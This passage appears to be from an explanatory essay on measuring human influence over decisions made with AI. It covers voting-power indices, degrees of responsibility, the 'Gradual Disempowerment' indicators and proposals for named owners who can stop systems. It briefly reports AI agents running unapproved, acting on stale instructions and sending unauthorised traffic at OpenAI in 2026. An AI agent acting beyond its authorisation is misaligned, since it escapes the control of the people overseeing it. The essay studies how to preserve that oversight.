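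Rules that people fix in advance raise the opposite problem, because they let human decisions have an effect when nobody is present. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of stock exchanges that halt trading when prices move past a set level. Nobody needs to decide anything on the day of a crash, so a measure of what people did that day would show no human influence, even though the people who wrote the rule determined when trading stopped. According to the paper, rules "do not eliminate discretion; they relocate it" to whoever defines the trigger, measures it and checks that it has occurred.

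A rule can also outlast the reason for it. An AI agent may keep carrying out an instruction after the person who gave it has changed jobs, because the agent stores the instruction but not its purpose. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which 82% of organisations had found unapproved agents running, though they warn that a company selling control tools commissioned the survey. They propose that every agent have a named owner, a one-line purpose written by that owner and an expiry date. The office's threshold could likewise lapse every year unless a manager renewed it, so that somebody would at least have to look at it.

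### Scores that become targets

Once an institution publishes a measure of human influence, its staff have a reason to improve the number. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention the surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing to operate on the sickest patients. They propose that laboratories publish how long they take to build a model and how long outsiders take to check it, and they expect the same problem there. A laboratory could start timing the build late or define the check so narrowly that it finishes early. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want an independent supervisor to keep the raw records and publish any change in the counting method.

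The variance share from the start of this section would be especially easy to manipulate. Suppose the office fixed the number of recommended refusals at 150 every month. The threshold would no longer contribute any variation, so the caseworker's share of the variance in the monthly total would rise from 0.8% to 100%. The office could then announce that a human determined all the variation in its refusals, even though he would treat each recommendation exactly as before and his share for a single claim would still be about 14%.

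### Power in a committee

Political scientists have long studied how much power individuals have over a collective decision. In 1954 Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik applied the Shapley value to voting. Their index supposes that voters join in support of a proposal one at a time, and defines a voter's power as the share of all possible orders in which that voter turns the proposal from losing to winning. John Banzhaf's 1965 index measures how often one voter's choice would decide the result across every combination of votes the others could cast.

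Suppose the benefits office needs at least 51 of 100 votes to change its threshold. The director has 50 votes, her deputy has 49 and a staff representative has 1.

| | Votes | Shapley-Shubik | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director | 50 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Deputy | 49 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Staff representative | 1 | 1/6 | 1/4 |

The deputy and the representative have equal power, because either can give the director a majority and, even together, they can't win without her. The Shapley-Shubik scores add up to 1, but the Banzhaf scores in this form do not, so analysts often rescale them.

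Both indices measure a voter's power before the vote, so they don't depend on how anyone votes. In an election with eleven equal voters, each has a Shapley-Shubik score of 1/11 and a Banzhaf score of 252/1,024, or about 25%, whether the result is 6–5 or 11–0. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is calculated from the votes actually cast, so each winning voter's score is 1 if the result is 6–5 and 1/6 if it is 11–0.

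The Banzhaf index treats all combinations of the other votes as equally likely. Suppose that five of eleven committee members always vote as the same AI system advises. The advice then decides the result unless the other six members all agree, so it is decisive in 62 of 64 combinations, or 97%. One of the six independent members decides the result only if the other five all vote against the advice, which happens in 1 of 32 combinations, or 3%. An index calculated from the committee's rules would still give every member 25%. The five members' own views would no longer affect the result, and the other six members would have lost most of their influence even though they took no advice.

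### Responsibility that doesn't divide

The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees use similar counting for actual events. They treat an act as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of acts that was sufficient for the outcome. When eleven people elect a candidate unanimously, any six votes are sufficient, and each of those six is necessary for the set to be sufficient, so all eleven votes are causes. Braham and van Hees then derive *degrees of causation* by comparing how often each person's act is a necessary element of such a set. Each of the eleven voters gets 1/11 for the unanimous victory, and each of the six winning voters gets 1/6 for a 6–5 victory, so the shares add up to 1 in both cases.

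They have also studied *responsibility voids*, in which a group produces a bad outcome but no individual in it is morally responsible. George and colleagues' group scores for traffic address a causal version of this gap. Braham and van Hees argue that avoiding voids can fragment responsibility, so that different people answer for different features of the result. The benefits office is similar. A manager can answer for how many claims it refused in March, the system's designers for which claims it refused, and the caseworker for a few exceptions. It's less clear who answers for whether the refusals as a whole were fair.

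In *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games*, Heitzig and Hiller (2020) doubt that shares should add up. If two people shoot a third at the same moment, each seems more than half as responsible as a lone killer would be. Then either the pair is more than 100% responsible, or the pair's score isn't the sum of its members' scores.

They set out requirements that a good measure might meet and test several formulas against them. Each formula measures responsibility in units of probability, but none assigns probabilities to what other people will choose. The table shows the results of four of these formulas for the 11–0 election, assuming that Mr. B's victory was a bad outcome and that nobody knew how the others would vote.

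| Formula | What increases an agent's responsibility | One voter | All eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed likelihood | Raising the probability of the outcome even if everything else goes well | 0 | 1 |
| Worst case | Raising the lowest probability the agent could guarantee if everything else goes badly | 0 | 1 |
| Risk | Doing something that could have made the difference in some scenario | 1 | 1 |
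| Negligence | Taking more risk than necessary | 1 | 1 |

Under the first two formulas, each of the eleven voters scores 0, but the group scores 1. Under the other two, the individual scores add up to 11. The individual scores would add up to the group score if officials decided the election by drawing one ballot at random, but real institutions rarely make decisions this way. In such a lottery, each vote for Mr. B adds 1/11 to his chance of winning, however the others vote.

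No formula meets all the requirements, and each fails in a way that would matter to an office:

- **Guaranteed likelihood** gives a score of 0 to someone who fires a gun at a prisoner without knowing that it isn't loaded. It also depends on the order in which the modeller lists the votes. If the eleven vote in sequence, the sixth voter gets a score of 1 and the others get 0, even if none of them knew about the earlier votes.
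- **Worst case** gives a minority no responsibility however it votes, because the majority could have elected Mr. B anyway.
- **Risk** can make responsibility unavoidable. In an election with several acceptable candidates, a vote for one of them might split the opposition to the bad candidate, so a single voter has full responsibility whatever they do.
- **Negligence** gives the same voter no responsibility whatever they do, because no way of voting is free of risk.

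With every formula except guaranteed likelihood, a group can also be less responsible than one of its members. If one person votes for the bad candidate and ten vote against, the risk formula gives that person a responsibility of 1 and the group of eleven a responsibility of 0.

Heitzig and Hiller also adopt two requirements that exclude the Banzhaf index and any equal division of responsibility. First, a group's score shouldn't change if one person takes over the decisions of two of its members. This requirement would stop an office from diluting responsibility by adding signatures. Second, it shouldn't matter whether an uncertain consequence comes from somebody else's choice or from a process that nobody chose. Replacing half a committee with software would therefore leave the remaining members' responsibility unchanged. That may be fair to them, but it means these scores can't show how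 much of the committee's power people have lost.

The choice of formula would also affect whether managers are held responsible. Heitzig and Hiller discuss a group that orders one member to act, when the member could disobey but would not act without the order. The guaranteed-likelihood formula assigns responsibility only to the member, while the other three also assign it to the group. If the benefits office's managers instructed the compliant caseworker to follow the system, only he would be responsible for the refusals under the guaranteed-likelihood formula.

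### Indicators for a whole society

Some researchers try to measure people's collective influence without assigning it to individuals. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose control of its institutions without any AI system seizing power. People influence the economy, culture and government deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. But institutions also serve people because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that need would disappear if AI did the work. Labour has received around 60% of US national income for over a century. If that share fell towards zero, companies and governments would have less reason to care what people want, even if everybody could still vote.

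The researchers propose indicators for each of the three areas. All of them would be useful warnings, but most measure something other than whether human choices change the outcome:

| Area | Indicator | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's and AI's shares of national income | Employees who carry out plans made by AI, and owners who direct AI without working |
| Economy | Share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | Executives who sign whatever AI proposes |
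| Economy | Amount that AI spends without supervision | Spending that a supervisor approves unread |
| Culture | Share of popular content made mainly by people | Writers who take their ideas from AI |
| Culture | Number and depth of relationships between people and AI | Whether these relationships change what people believe or do |
| Politics | Complexity of legislation | Simple laws that AI wrote, and complex ones that people wrote |
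| Politics | AI's role in courts, policy and security | Whether officials would have decided differently without it |
| Politics | How well democratic procedures influence results | Whether AI shaped what voters wanted |

The last indicator comes closest to human causal influence. It measures whether policy changes when voters change their minds, which corresponds to intervening on the caseworker's view. But researchers can't randomly assign new opinions to a country's voters, so they would have to rely on historical comparisons.

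Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that many of these systems have no external standard for judging how well they serve people. They also leave open how to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence, and at what point a loss becomes critical. So a fall in labour's share from 60% to 50% would be hard to interpret, even though it would be easy to measure.

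An improvement in one indicator can also hide a loss elsewhere. Suppose AI takes over most jobs, and the government taxes its owners to pay everybody an income. People would have as much to spend as before, so their influence as consumers would appear intact. But they would now depend on the government for their income, while the government would no longer depend on their taxes. The researchers call this a shifted burden, so they want to track how the three areas affect one another. Combining the indicators into a single index would obscure this shift.

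### A person who can say no

Rosenbacke and colleagues take a different approach, and look for control in identifiable people. They define it as the capacity to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop it or reverse it while that can still change the outcome. Those people must also answer for failing to act. If a decision can't be reversed, they must be able to prevent it. The proposal concerns advanced AI, but the researchers apply it to everyone from laboratories to hospitals that use AI in their own decisions. An organisation that claims to be in control has to supply four things:

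- a named person who owns the decision, since a committee or job title isn't enough,
- the date on which the arrangement took effect,
- a number that outsiders can check, such as how many decisions changed after somebody challenged them, and
- a stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation, or an admission that nobody has.

For the benefits office, an answer might be that Maria Lind has been responsible for the refusal threshold since 1 March, that staff have challenged two changes to it and reversed one, and that she suspended the system for a day in June to check that the office could do so. Giving this answer doesn't require estimating a probability or knowing how society would look without AI. If the office can't name anyone responsible, that is also a finding.

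A person can be named on file without having any influence, like the compliant caseworker who signs the decisions. The number of decisions changed after a challenge comes closer to measuring influence, and Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer it to a count of stops. Frequent stops may mean that a supervisor is vigilant, or that people made too many mistakes earlier in the process. The number of changed decisions is still ambiguous in the same way as an override rate.

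Formal powers may also go unused or be used too late. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, used many of its broad powers over Credit Suisse before the bank collapsed in 2023, but not the strongest. At OpenAI, engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. During those two months, a person with full authority to stop the agents would have had little reason to use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues support their proposal with older examples, such as bank supervision and the cord that lets any worker stop a Toyota production line. They accept that theory doesn't prove that their measures will work.

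The criterion also misses changes that nobody decides on. Labour's share of income could collapse even if every company in a country had a named executive with good reasons for automating her own department. Rosenbacke and colleagues recognise this problem among AI laboratories, each of which can slow its own work but not its rivals'. Kulveit and colleagues' indicators would show the collapse but wouldn't identify anyone who could stop it.

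An inspector who reports only the percentage of decisions with a named owner can miss an unowned decision that affects many claims. In a month when the benefits office decides 1,000 claims and changes its threshold once, it makes 1,001 decisions. If the caseworker signs every claim but nobody owns the threshold, 99.9% of the decisions have a named owner, even though the threshold change alters the outcome of 94 claims.
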